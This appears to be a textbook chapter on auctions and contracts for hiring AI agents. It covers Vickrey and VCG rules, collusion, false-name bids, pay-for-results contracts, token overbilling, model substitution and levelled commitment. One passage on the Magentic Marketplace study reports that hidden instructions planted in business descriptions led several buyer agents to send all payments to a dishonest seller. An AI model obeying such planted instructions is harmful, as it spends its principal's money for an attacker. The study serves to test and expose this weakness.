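In 1961, the economist William Vickrey analysed a rule that removes this temptation. In the version for hiring, providers submit sealed bids, the lowest bidder wins, and the buyer pays the winner the second-lowest bid. If all three providers bid their true costs, A wins and receives 26. The table shows A's profit under both payment rules when B bids 26 and C bids 35.

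| A's bid | Profit if the winner receives its own bid | Profit if the winner receives the second-lowest bid |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (true cost) | 0 | 6 |
| 25 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 | 0 (B wins) | 0 (B wins) |

A provider with cost *c* can do no better than to bid *c*. If the lowest bid among its rivals is *m*, the provider receives *m* when it wins, whatever it bid, so its own bid determines only whether it wins.

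- If *m* is above *c*, winning earns *m* − *c*. A bid of *c* wins. Any other bid either wins the same amount or loses the job and earns nothing.
- If *m* is below *c*, winning means a loss of *c* − *m*. A bid of *c* avoids it. Any other bid either avoids it too or wins the job at a loss.
- If *m* equals *c*, the provider earns nothing either way.

The argument holds whatever the rivals bid, so a provider does not need to guess their costs. For instance, B could win by bidding 18, but it would then receive 20 for work that costs it 26.

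The buyer pays 26 for work that costs 20, and the extra 6 is in effect the price of learning who is cheapest. If A works carefully, the buyer's expected gain is 90 − 26 = 64. Together with A's profit of 6, this adds up to the full surplus of 70.

*Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) reviews several weaknesses of the rule, including lying auctioneers and the exposure of sensitive information. A buyer that runs its own auction could see A's bid of 20, invent a rival bid of 21 and pay A only 21. A buyer that has learned A's true cost could also refuse to pay more than 21 next time, and a provider that expects this has a reason to hide its cost after all. The proof also assumes that a provider knows its cost when it bids. TRACONET's centres often did not know theirs, because their costs depended on which other jobs they later won.

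### The auction reveals cost but not quality

Suppose a fourth provider, D, joins the auction and plans to work cheaply, at a cost of 5. The same proof shows that D's best bid is 5. D wins, receives A's bid of 20 and earns 15. The buyer's expected gain falls from 64 to 30, because cheap work is worth only 50 to the buyer on average.

If all four providers can work cheaply at a cost of 5, they all bid 5, and the winner receives 5 and makes no profit. The buyer gains 45, which is still 19 less than it would have gained from careful work by A. Every provider has truthfully reported the cost of the work it plans to do, but the buyer cannot tell from the bids what kind of work that is.

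An eligibility condition like Smith's lets the buyer check whether a provider has a sensor, but not whether it will work carefully. The buyer could instead make payment depend on whether the report is correct, or give more weight to bids from providers it trusts. *Multi-Agent Negotiation Using Trust and Persuasion* (Ramchurn, 2005) combines a task auction with trust evaluations for this purpose.

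### Collusion and false names

The second-price rule also depends on providers bidding independently. If B agrees to stay out of the auction between A, B and C, A still wins with its bid of 20 but is paid C's 35 instead of 26, and the two can share the extra 9. B gains nothing by breaking the agreement, since it would have to bid below 20 to win. Collusion is less stable when the winner is paid its own bid. A must then raise its bid to profit from the arrangement, and if it bids 34, for example, B can earn 7 by breaking the agreement and bidding 33.

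Bidders may not need to talk to each other to keep prices low. Klemperer (2002) describes a rising-price auction for ten blocks of radio spectrum. Mannesmann and T-Mobil each left half of the blocks to the other, because each could expect retaliation if it kept bidding on the other's half. The auction closed after two rounds, and both companies paid the same low price.

Bidders have more opportunities for manipulation when a buyer fills several jobs at once. The usual extension of Vickrey's rule is then the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. It chooses the bids that cover all the jobs at the lowest total cost, and pays each winner its own bid plus the amount by which its participation lowers that total. For a single report, A is again paid 26, its bid of 20 plus a saving of 6. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) showed that when a buyer hires for combinations of jobs, extra bidders who collude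 can make the buyer's costs much higher under VCG, but not when winners are paid what they bid.

A single provider can achieve something similar by posing as two. Suppose the buyer wants two reports. A can write each for 20, and a rival offers only the pair, for 50. Under one name, A receives its bid of 40 plus the saving of 10 over the rival's bid, or 50. If A registers a second name and bids 20 for one report under each, removing either name would force the buyer to accept the rival's bid of 50. VCG therefore pays each name its bid of 20 plus the full saving of 10, so A receives 60 in total.

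Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, discovered that bidders can gain by using several names in auctions that sell goods. In their example, a bidder pays 12 for two items when bidding under one name, but only 5 for each when bidding under two. They also proved that no auction for combinations of goods can both make false names unprofitable and always give the goods to the bidders who value them most. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction is safe from false names under some conditions, for example when the items are identical and each further one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. False names don't help a provider in an auction for a single job either, because an extra bid of its own can only lower its payment.

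In an open system, an agent may need only a new e-mail address to get a new name. Identity checks make false names harder to obtain, but a firm with several legal entities could still enter more than once.

### Allocating many tasks

Twenty tasks can form more than a million combinations, and a provider may have a different cost for each. In TRACONET, the time needed to calculate even one exact marginal cost grew exponentially with the size of the problem, so Sandholm's centres used approximations. A buyer using VCG has to find the cheapest allocation of all the tasks, then repeat the search once for each winner, leaving that winner out, to calculate how much that winner saved.

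Approximating the cheapest allocation saves time but can weaken agents' incentive to bid truthfully, because VCG payments guarantee that incentive only if the chosen allocation is the cheapest. Trading one task at a time is simpler, but agents can get stuck with an allocation that no single exchange would improve, even though moving several tasks together would.

### Do language-model buyers compare offers?

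Auctions of this kind work only if the buyer collects the bids and compares them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built at Microsoft, shows how language-model agents choose when no auction rule makes them wait for more bids. Some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A buyer agent could search for businesses, message them, receive order proposals and pay for one. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300.

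All the customers, menus and prices were synthetic. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating, and an order missing even one of them was worth nothing. A complete order was worth twice the average price of its items. The buyer agent had instructions to find the business that met every requirement at the lowest price. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

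In tests of proposal order, buyers chose the first proposal to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first in some conditions. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference for the first proposal in the contractor market, where it chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The paper's summary reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the first proposal, but the advantage for GPT-4.1 in that market was only 4.5-fold.

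These percentages do not show how much the customers lost, because a buyer choosing among three equally good proposals loses nothing by taking the first. Most of the models also did well in another test, in which a perfect search gave each buyer the three best-matching businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. The scoring may have helped, since a missing feature lowered the score far more than a slightly high price did.

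The evidence of harm is stronger for longer lists of search results. As the number of results rose from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses listed. Gemini contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that early proposals from a longer list are more likely to be poor, and that buyers then accept them. Longer conversations may also have confused the models, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

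Some buyers also trusted what businesses wrote about themselves. The researchers added fake awards, fake customer reviews and hidden instructions to business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare more offers. The researchers also generated the businesses' price lists, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether seller agents misstate their costs. But if buyers take the first acceptable offer, a provider gains more from answering quickly than from lowering its price, and the second-price rule can't be applied because there is no second bid. A marketplace could prevent this by holding all bids until a deadline and then passing them on together. Smith's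 protocol already had a deadline, but it let a manager award the task as soon as a satisfactory bid arrived. This saved time, and the computers involved had no reason to overcharge.

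## Contracts that pay for results when effort is hidden

A contract can make a provider work carefully by paying enough extra for a correct report. An auction doesn't do this, though it can find the provider with the lowest cost.

### The smallest payment that buys careful work

In the running example, careful work costs 20 and succeeds 90% of the time, while cheap work costs 5 and succeeds half the time. Suppose the buyer promises to pay *s* for a correct report and *w* for a wrong one, and the provider then decides how to work. If the buyer wants careful work, the payments must satisfy two conditions. Under the participation constraint, the provider must expect at least as much from taking the job as from refusing it, which here earns it nothing:

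0.9*s* + 0.1*w* − 20 ≥ 0

Under the incentive constraint, it must expect at least as much from careful work as from cheap work:

0.9*s* + 0.1*w* − 20 ≥ 0.5*s* + 0.5*w* − 5

The incentive constraint simplifies to 0.4(*s* − *w*) ≥ 15. Careful work raises the chance of a correct report by 40 percentage points but costs the provider 15 more, so the provider will work carefully only if a correct report pays at least 37.5 more than a wrong one.

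The provider also has limited liability, so here neither payment can be negative. The buyer therefore does best to pay nothing for a wrong report and 37.5 for a correct one. At 37.5 the provider is indifferent between the two ways of working. Economists usually assume that an indifferent provider does what the buyer prefers, but a real buyer could pay slightly more for a correct report to be safe.

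A careful provider collects the 37.5 nine times in ten, so the contract costs the buyer 33.75 on average. The provider then earns 13.75 more than its cost, and the buyer gains 90 − 33.75 = 56.25. If the buyer settled for cheap work, it could pay a flat 5 and gain 45.

Covering the provider's costs would not be enough to induce careful work. A payment of 22.22 for a correct report would average 20 for careful work, which satisfies the participation constraint. But the provider would make no profit by working carefully and about 6 by working cheaply.

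The provider gets its 13.75 because of limited liability. If it could pay a penalty of 13.75 for a wrong report, the buyer could cut the payment for a correct one to 23.75. The difference between being right and being wrong would still be 37.5, but the provider would receive only 20 on average, and the buyer would keep the whole surplus of 70.

Because the buyer has to leave the provider this extra gain, it sometimes gives up careful work that would raise the total surplus. Each unit of extra cost adds 2.25 (0.9 / 0.4) to the average payment, so the buyer does better with careful work only if it costs at most 20 more than cheap work. Careful work raises the total surplus whenever it costs less than 40 more.

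### When the check makes mistakes

Suppose the buyer can no longer tell for certain whether a report is correct, and relies on a check that passes 95% of correct reports and 20% of wrong ones. Careful work then passes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5% of the time, and cheap work 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 57.5%. Care now raises the chance of payment by only 30 percentage points, so the payment for a pass rises to 15 / 0.3 = 50.

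| Wrong reports that pass | Careful work passes | Cheap work passes | Payment for a pass | Average payment | Provider's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (perfect check) | 90% | 50% | 37.50 | 33.75 | 13.75 | 56.25 |
| 20% | 87.5% | 57.5% | 50.00 | 43.75 | 23.75 | 46.25 |
| 30% | 88.5% | 62.5% | 57.69 | 51.06 | 31.06 | 38.94 |

With 20% wrong passes, the surplus is still 70, but 10 of it moves from the buyer to the provider. With 30%, the buyer would gain only 38.94 from careful work, so it buys cheap work instead, gaining 45, and the surplus falls to 45. The buyer switches to cheap work at about 22%.

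Rejecting correct reports does less harm than passing wrong ones. If a check failed 20% of correct reports but never passed a wrong one, the buyer would have to pay 46.88 for a pass, but it would pay less often, so its average payment would stay at 33.75. A buyer should therefore usually prefer a strict check to a lenient one, unless the provider dislikes risk.

These calculations assume the check's error rates are fixed. If a provider learns to write wrong reports that tend to pass the check, the error rate rises and the contract may stop working.

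### What payment per token rewards

Payment per token ties the provider's income to the length of an answer, not its correctness. Suppose the buyer pays 0.003 per token, or 30 for a report of 10,000 tokens, the same as the flat fee in the original example. If the provider pads a cheap report to 12,000 tokens at the same cost per token, it receives 36 and spends 6. Its profit rises from 25 to 30, though the report is no more likely to be correct. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out in *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) that a subscription can lead the provider to settle for lower quality to save costs, which is also the weakness of the flat fee.

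Customers who pay per token often have to trust the provider's count, because they see only the text, and the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that payment per token gives the provider a reason to report a division with more tokens than the model produced. Publishing the model's probabilities for each next token makes the longest plausible division hard to compute, but a dishonest provider could still gain significantly in many cases by using a quick approximate method. Charging per character removes the reason to misreport, but it would still reward providers for padding the text or using a cheaper model.

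A provider can also bill for one model and use another. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes a healthcare company that wants the most advanced model to summarise medical notes. The provider could send some of the notes to a smaller model and expect the customer to blame any poor summaries on the randomness of language models.

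*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response reveals such partial substitution. Differences among honest providers also make it harder to detect, because they run the same model with different settings. The paper's test measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it. With 200 requests, other tests that allowed for the same range of honest settings had no power to detect a provider that replaced 10% of answers.

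*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that substitution was widespread among the "shadow" services it audited, which sell unofficial access to well-known models. This doesn't show that the companies that build those models also make substitutions.

### Who maximises profit

The contracts in this section assume that the provider does whatever earns it the most. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen defend this assumption partly by treating an AI agent and the company behind it as a single party. The company wants to maximize its profit, and it can design or train its agents accordingly.

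Their evidence is a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, said the decline happened because the model began to decide for itself how long to think and its default effort setting changed to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as increasing the provider's profit. The case shows that a provider can change how much work goes into an answer, but it is weak evidence that profit was the motive, because the changes were also meant to make answers faster.

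The assumption is safer for companies than for language models. A company that decides which model answers a request has an interest in keeping costs down, whatever the model tends to do. For models that choose their own effort, the evidence is mixed. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models responded to contracts, but in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) detected no effect on success when the prompt described incentives.

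### A contract as a statistical test

To deter a seller from substituting a worse model, a buyer needs a payment rule that makes the better model more profitable for the seller on average. The buyer doesn't have to detect the substitution in any particular case. Saig and colleagues showed that finding the best such rule amounts to finding the best statistical test.

Imagine that the buyer used each report to guess how the provider had worked, and guessed "careful" whenever the report was correct. After cheap work, it would guess "careful" 50% of the time, which is a false positive. After careful work, it would guess "cheap" 10% of the time, a false negative. The two error rates add up to 0.6, and the smallest possible payment for a correct report is the extra cost of careful work divided by one minus this sum:

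15 / (1 − 0.6) = 37.5

The average payment depends on a ratio instead, the rate of false positives divided by the rate at which the test recognises careful work:

15 / (1 − 0.5 / 0.9) = 33.75

The link is more useful when there are more than two results, such as quality scores from 1 to 10, because the buyer then has to decide which scores to reward. Saig and colleagues proved that the test with the lowest sum of errors gives the contract with the smallest maximum payment, and the test with the lowest ratio gives the one with the smallest average payment. If every higher score is stronger evidence of the costlier model, the contract with the smallest maximum payment pays a fixed sum for every score above some threshold and nothing below it.

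The theorem also covers a buyer that doesn't know the provider's exact costs. It needs only an upper limit on the cost difference between the most expensive and the cheapest ways of working, and this limit replaces the 15 in the formulas. If the buyer knew only that careful work cost at most 20 more than cheap work, it would have to pay 50 for a correct report, or 45 on average. That would leave it with 45, the same as it could get from cheap work.

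A contract costs more when the provider has a middle option. Suppose the provider could also spend 12 and be right 75% of the time. To make careful work at least as profitable, the buyer would have to pay 53.33 for a correct report, because careful work is right only 15 percentage points more often. The average payment would then be 48, which is more than careful work is worth to a buyer that can get cheap work for 5.

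Saig and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on CodeLlama, a family of programming models. They calculated the payment for working code that would lead a provider to use the largest version rather than either of two smaller ones. They did this for two benchmarks, one with 974 entry-level programming problems and one with 164 harder problems. The contract for the easier benchmark was more expensive because the largest model's lead was smaller there. Allowing for uncertain costs raised the payments by about 15% on both benchmarks.

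In another calculation, payment depended on a score from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 gave to answers from Llama 2 models. Among contracts in which a higher score never lowers the payment, the one with the lowest average payment averaged $4.82 per million tokens. It paid $12.20 for the highest-quality answers and nothing for the rest, which might put off a risk-averse provider. The contract with the smallest maximum payment paid at most $6.63 but averaged $5.48. It paid nothing for the lowest score, a base rate for scores in between and more for the highest.

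These figures allow for uncertain costs. The paper says this uncertainty raised the maximum payment by only 1.7%, but the amounts it reports, $6.16 and $6.63, differ by 7.6%.

Saig and colleagues took the models' success rates from benchmarks, estimated their costs from energy use, and calculated which payments would make the largest model the most profitable. No provider took part in either exercise. The calculations assume that a provider would choose the most profitable model and that both sides already know how often each model succeeds.

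### Paying a share of the value

A provider that runs language models usually decides both which model to use and how many tokens it may spend on a task. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies both decisions under a linear contract, which pays the provider a fixed share α of the result's value. In the running example, a report is worth either 100 or nothing, so a payment of 37.5 for a correct report is the same as a share of 37.5%.

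In their model, quality rises with the number of tokens *x* but levels off:

*q*(*x*) = *M*(1 − *e*^(−*kx*))

Here *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and *k* determines how quickly it gets there. Early tokens add a lot of accuracy and later ones very little. The provider keeps spending until its share of the next improvement no longer covers the cost of a token, *c*. It spends nothing at all unless its share is above an activation threshold:

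τ = *c* / (*Mk*)

Above this threshold, the provider spends ln(α/τ)/*k* tokens and reaches an accuracy of *M*(1 − τ/α).

Now suppose the provider can choose between a weaker model and a stronger one that costs more per token. If the stronger model also has the higher activation threshold, the provider uses the weaker one when its share of the value is low. As the share grows, profit from the stronger model eventually rises faster, and the two profits become equal at a switching threshold θ. Above θ, the provider uses the stronger model. If θ is greater than 1, no share is enough to make the provider switch, and the stronger model would not be worth its cost even to a buyer that ran it itself. If the stronger model has the lower activation threshold, the provider never uses the weaker one.

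The buyer pays a share α of the value and keeps (1 − α). If only one model were available, the best α for the buyer would be √τ. With two models, the buyer has to compare the best it can do with each. If √τ for the stronger model is below the switching threshold θ, the buyer must raise α to θ to get that model.

The effect can be large. For two Llama 3.2 models on maths problems, Sreenivas and Larson estimate that the provider switches from the smaller to the larger at a share of 0.367. With their fitted values, accuracy jumps at that point from about 47% to about 70%. If each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1, the buyer's best share for the smaller model is 0.14, at which it keeps about 37. Raising the share to just under 0.367 would reduce this to 30, because the provider would still use the smaller model. At 0.367 the buyer keeps about 45.

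A flat fee on top of the share wouldn't change the model or the number of tokens, so with limited liability the best flat fee is zero. Without limited liability, the buyer could let the provider keep the full value of the result and charge it a fee in advance. In the running example, the buyer could charge 70, and the provider would then break even only by working carefully. Economists call this "selling the firm", and Sreenivas and Larson concede that it isn't always realistic.

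They fitted the quality curve to models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families on 2,962 questions from MATH, a set of competition-style maths problems, and 12,032 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The curve fitted closely once they added an initial stretch in which the model generates tokens without getting any answers right. For the DeepSeek reasoning models, this stretch lasted about 1,000 tokens on MATH. The provider pays for these tokens too, which usually delays the switch to a more expensive model.

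A simple learning program then acted as the provider, with no access to the fitted curves. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, chose a model and a token limit, and observed its profit on a batch of 16 questions. The table compares the switching thresholds the theory predicted with those the program learned.

| Weaker and stronger model | Benchmark | Predicted threshold | Learned threshold |
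|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | MATH | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | MATH | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | MATH | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | MMLU-Pro | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.339 | 0.286 |

The program also learned to stay with one model where the theory predicted it should. For example, when it had to choose between Llama 1B and DeepSeek 1.5B on MATH, the predicted threshold was 1.331, and the program always chose Llama. A second program, which played the buyer, tried different shares with the trained provider and settled close to the share the theory predicted would be best.

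The agreement supports the quality curve and shows that a profit-seeking program can find the predicted choices by trial and error. It can't show that providers seek profit, because Sreenivas and Larson built that goal into the program. They also set the stronger model's cost in most pairings to make a switch occur, so the thresholds are weak evidence about actual market prices.

They also put three larger language models in the provider's place and told them to maximise profit. These models chose the stronger option more often as the share rose, but they switched less sharply than the learning program, and two of them chose it too often below the threshold. All three spent too few tokens to maximise profit. So even when a language model has the goal that the theory assumes, it may respond to a contract only approximately.

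### Buying a second check only when it is needed

Good checks can be expensive. In the running example, a buyer gains 56.25 with a perfect check, before paying for it, and 46.25 with a free check that passes 20% of wrong reports. If the buyer had to use the same check for every report, it would pay at most 10 for the perfect one.

The buyer can do better by combining the two checks. Suppose the perfect check costs 8. The buyer runs the free check on every report, pays nothing for those that fail, and buys the perfect check only for those that pass. It promises 39.47 for a report that passes both. Careful work passes both 85.5% of the time and cheap work 47.5%, a large enough difference to cover the extra 15. The average payment is again 33.75, but the buyer buys the perfect check for only 87.5% of reports, at an average cost of 7. It gains 49.25, compared with 48.25 if it bought the perfect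 check every time.

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) call such arrangements adaptive contracts in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*. They calculated one from data on how three OpenAI models answered 805 prompts. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the costly check was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed the buyer would gain $2 from each answer that won the comparison.

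The best contract for getting the provider to use GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models, has the buyer inspect only short answers. The buyer pays $0.47 for a short answer that wins the comparison, nothing for one that loses, and $0.03 for any long answer. The buyer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than with the best contract that does not adapt.

Paying for long answers could lead a provider to pad a short answer to avoid inspection, but with these payments, padding would be worthwhile only if the short answer had less than about a 6% chance of winning. The calculation itself lets the provider choose only among the three models, and the size of the buyer's gain depends on the assumed $2.

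Saig and colleagues studied a coding task using the success rates of six OpenAI models at fixing reported bugs. The buyer ran two tests first and could then pay for eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, the buyer did best to run them after the model passed both of the first two. At higher prices, the buyer did best to run them only after the model failed both, probably because a good model seldom does. At still higher prices, the buyer did best not to run them at all.

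These small cases are easy to compute. Finding the best adaptive contract is also manageable when there are few models, or when the two checks are independent and the buyer wants the best model. In other cases, finding even a good approximation can take impractically long.

Random inspection seems an easier way to save money. If the buyer inspects one report in ten and pays 375 when it finds a correct one, the average payment is still 33.75, but the cost of the perfect check falls from 8 to 0.80 per report. Inspecting one in a thousand and paying 37,500 would be cheaper still. The buyer can always save more by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment, so no contract of this kind is the best one.

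A provider might reasonably doubt that the buyer would pay 37,500, or refuse to work for such a small chance of payment. Saig and colleagues consider two restrictions that rule out such contracts. Under the first, the buyer can't commit in advance to how often it will inspect, so the provider believes in random inspection only if the buyer would be equally well off inspecting or not. Under the second, an inspection can lower the payment but never raise it. The second restriction removes the saving in the running example. If the buyer used only the perfect check, inspected half of the reports and withheld payment for the wrong ones it found, it would have to promise 75 per report and would pay 71.25 on average.

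### Customers who can leave at any time

All of these contracts cover a job of fixed length. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) point out in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that customers can usually leave an AI service at any time, and that this can cause a contract that works for a single job to fail.

Suppose the buyer pays 37.5 for each correct report and leaves as soon as it has one. The provider then collects one payment whether it works carefully or cheaply. It needs 1.11 attempts on average if it works carefully, at a total cost of 22.22, and two if it works cheaply, at a total cost of 10. Cheap work is therefore more profitable whatever the size of the payment.

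The same thing happens whenever the two ways of working differ more in cost than in success rate. On one coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost more than three times as much.

Paying for a perfect record has the opposite problem. For a job of exactly two reports, the buyer could pay 53.57 if both are correct and nothing otherwise. If the provider has to decide how to work on both before it learns whether either is right, this is enough to make careful work worthwhile. It costs the buyer 43.39 on average, much less than the 67.50 for two separate contracts, because two correct reports are better evidence of care than one. But if the service is open-ended and the buyer leaves after the first wrong report, the service always ends with a wrong report, so the provider is never paid and has no reason to work carefully.

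Velasevic and colleagues looked for a contract that would work whatever rule the buyer used for leaving. In their solution, the buyer compares how likely the whole record is under cheap work and under careful work. In the running example, a correct report is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 times as likely under cheap work as under careful work, and a wrong one is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times as likely. The buyer multiplies these ratios over all the reports. When it leaves, it pays a fixed amount if the product is 1 or less, and nothing otherwise. It takes three correct reports to offset one wrong report, and six to offset two.

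The fixed amount has to be large enough to deter low effort under the exit rule that makes it most tempting. If the buyer may leave after one or two reports, that rule is to leave early only when the first report is wrong. The payment must then be 54.46, slightly more than the 53.57 needed when both sides know there will be exactly two reports. Velasevic and colleagues proved that no other contract that works for every exit rule has a smaller maximum payment.

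A careful provider can still lose its payment through bad luck. If the buyer raises the limit on the product from 1 to 20, a careful provider has at most a 5% chance of being refused payment, no matter when the buyer leaves. The buyer then has to promise a larger payment, because low-effort work also earns the payment more often.

Calculating the ratios requires knowing how often cheap work succeeds. Velasevic and colleagues describe a version that uses the quality the provider promised instead. Before each report, an auditor places an imaginary bet that the provider will fall short of that quality. The auditor's balance grows after poor results and shrinks after good ones. The provider receives its payment if the balance is below a limit when the service ends. In the running example, one stake reproduces the factors of 0.56 and 5 exactly. The auditor would need to know how often cheap work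 succeeds to choose that stake, but in tests on benchmark data, stakes close to the ideal one cost the buyer little more.

The paper's proofs assume that the provider picks the more profitable of two fixed policies, one better and one cheaper, but a real provider has more options. On the coding benchmark, a contract designed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made it more profitable than every other Claude model listed. But in invented examples, a contract that deterred one alternative could fail to deter another that was both less accurate and more expensive.

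The paper also assumes that the customer can set the terms, alone or together with other customers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few providers dominate the market, only customers with enough market power will be able to negotiate payment by results. They also describe a scenario in which such contracts spread because customers like them. Amazon's 2026 guidance on AI agents, for instance, suggests paying a recruiting agent a set amount for each successful candidate it screens and another for each successful hire. An employer may need months to tell whether a hire was successful, so the two sides would have to agree when to judge the result.

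## Contracts among agents: transfers, breach and spending limits

Besides rewarding a provider for a correct report, contracts can make it worthwhile for agents to stop harming one another, let a party leave a deal that no longer suits it, and limit what an agent spends or does for its owner. However, a contract protects the parties only against problems that someone thought to include in it.

### Side payments between learning agents

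In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose either to stay silent (cooperate) or to betray the other (defect). In a common version, they each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both betray. If only one betrays, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. Each suspect saves a year by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and serve two years instead of one.

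Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, let agents avoid the bad outcomes of social dilemmas by agreeing to transfer reward among themselves. One agent proposes a contract. If all the others accept it, the agents play the game and the transfers follow automatically. Otherwise, they play without a contract.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector pays 1.5 to a cooperator. With each year in prison counted as −1, agent A's payoffs change as follows:

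| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff without the contract | A's payoff with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | −1.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −3 | −1.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −2 | −2 |

Under the contract, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The transfer has to be larger than the gain from defecting, which is 1 here. If mutual cooperation instead gave each agent 3, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone defector got 5 while the cooperator got 0, defecting against a cooperator would gain 2, so a transfer of 1.5 would be too small.

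Christoffersen and colleagues proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a Markov game produces the largest possible total reward if everyone observes the state and all actions, and the agents can choose from a sufficiently rich set of contracts. A Markov game moves from one state to the next depending on what the players do and sometimes on chance. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own plan at any point in the game.

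The proposer can offer a contract under which any agent that departs from the best joint plan loses more than it gains. It can also require fixed payments to itself, as long as the others expect at least as much as they would get without a contract. Since the proposer keeps everything above those amounts, it does best when the total payoff is as large as possible.

The proposer therefore keeps the whole gain from cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A could add a clause under which B pays it 1 unconditionally. Both would still cooperate, but A would end up with 0 and B with −2, the same as B gets without a contract. The result can also fail if several agents make proposals.

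The buyer and the provider from the running example could use such a contract if the buyer could observe effort. At a flat fee of 30, the provider works cheaply and gains 25, while the buyer gains 20. If the buyer proposed the contract, it would offer 45 for careful work. The provider would still gain 25, and the buyer would gain 45. If the provider proposed it, it would ask for 70 and gain 50, and the buyer would still gain 20.

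A contract can work even when agents can't observe one another's actions, if the resulting state shows whether anyone departed from the plan and who did. For example, if two agents must each close their own gate, an open gate shows which of them failed to act. A wrong report doesn't show that the work was careless, because the error may be due to bad luck.

Christoffersen and colleagues also tested contracts with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In the game Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if some agent keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does better by leaving it to the others. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where few remain, so agents that pick too many deplete the supply for everyone. The contracts gave agents reward for cleaning in the first game and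 took reward from them for picking in depleted areas in the second. In both games, agents with contracts achieved a higher total reward than agents that learned to maximize their own reward without contracts.

The researchers chose what each contract would reward or penalise, and the agents only had to settle the size of the payment. The experiments therefore show that learning agents can use a suitable contract, but they do not show whether agents can find one. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024) also reports tests in simulated traffic. In all these simulations, the software transferred the rewards, so no agent could refuse to pay. Agents with different owners would need a payment system and someone to measure who had cleaned the river.

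### Paying to leave a contract

Circumstances can change after two agents sign a contract. In Smith's Contract Net, a manager could cancel a task that the contractor had partly finished, and the contractor had no reason to object because both were working on the same problem. If the contractor worked for a different owner, that owner would want compensation.

Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, give three reasons why it is often impractical for a contract to list in advance what should happen in each possible circumstance. First, owners don't know everything that might happen, or find it too laborious to program what they do know. Second, the number of combinations of events grows quickly, since every new task, broken machine or deal with somebody else can affect what the contract is worth. Third, sometimes only one side sees an event, and that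 side may lie about what happened.

Sandholm and Lesser propose a simpler arrangement, the levelled commitment contract. It sets a price and a penalty for each side, and either side can leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other. Neither has to give a reason, so nobody has to verify one. A very high penalty makes the contract binding in practice, and a penalty of zero lets either side leave for free.

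Suppose the buyer has promised 37.50 for a correct report. The provider expects a profit of 13.75 and the buyer a gain of 56.25, a total of 70. Before starting work, the provider receives another offer and has time for only one of the two jobs. The buyer has no replacement provider. The table shows what the provider does at different penalties and the two sides' total gain.

| Penalty for the provider | Other job earns a profit of 40 | Other job earns a profit of 90 |
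|---|---|---|
| 10 | Leaves, total 40 | Leaves, total 90 |
| 56.25 | Stays, total 70 | Leaves, total 90 |
| 100 | Stays, total 70 | Stays, total 70 |

The best penalty equals the buyer's loss. The provider then leaves only if the other job is worth more than the 70 the two would gain together. At a penalty of 60, both would be better off if the provider left for the larger job, as the provider would get 30 and the buyer 60. Limited liability does not necessarily prevent this, because the provider can pay the penalty from its profit on the new job.

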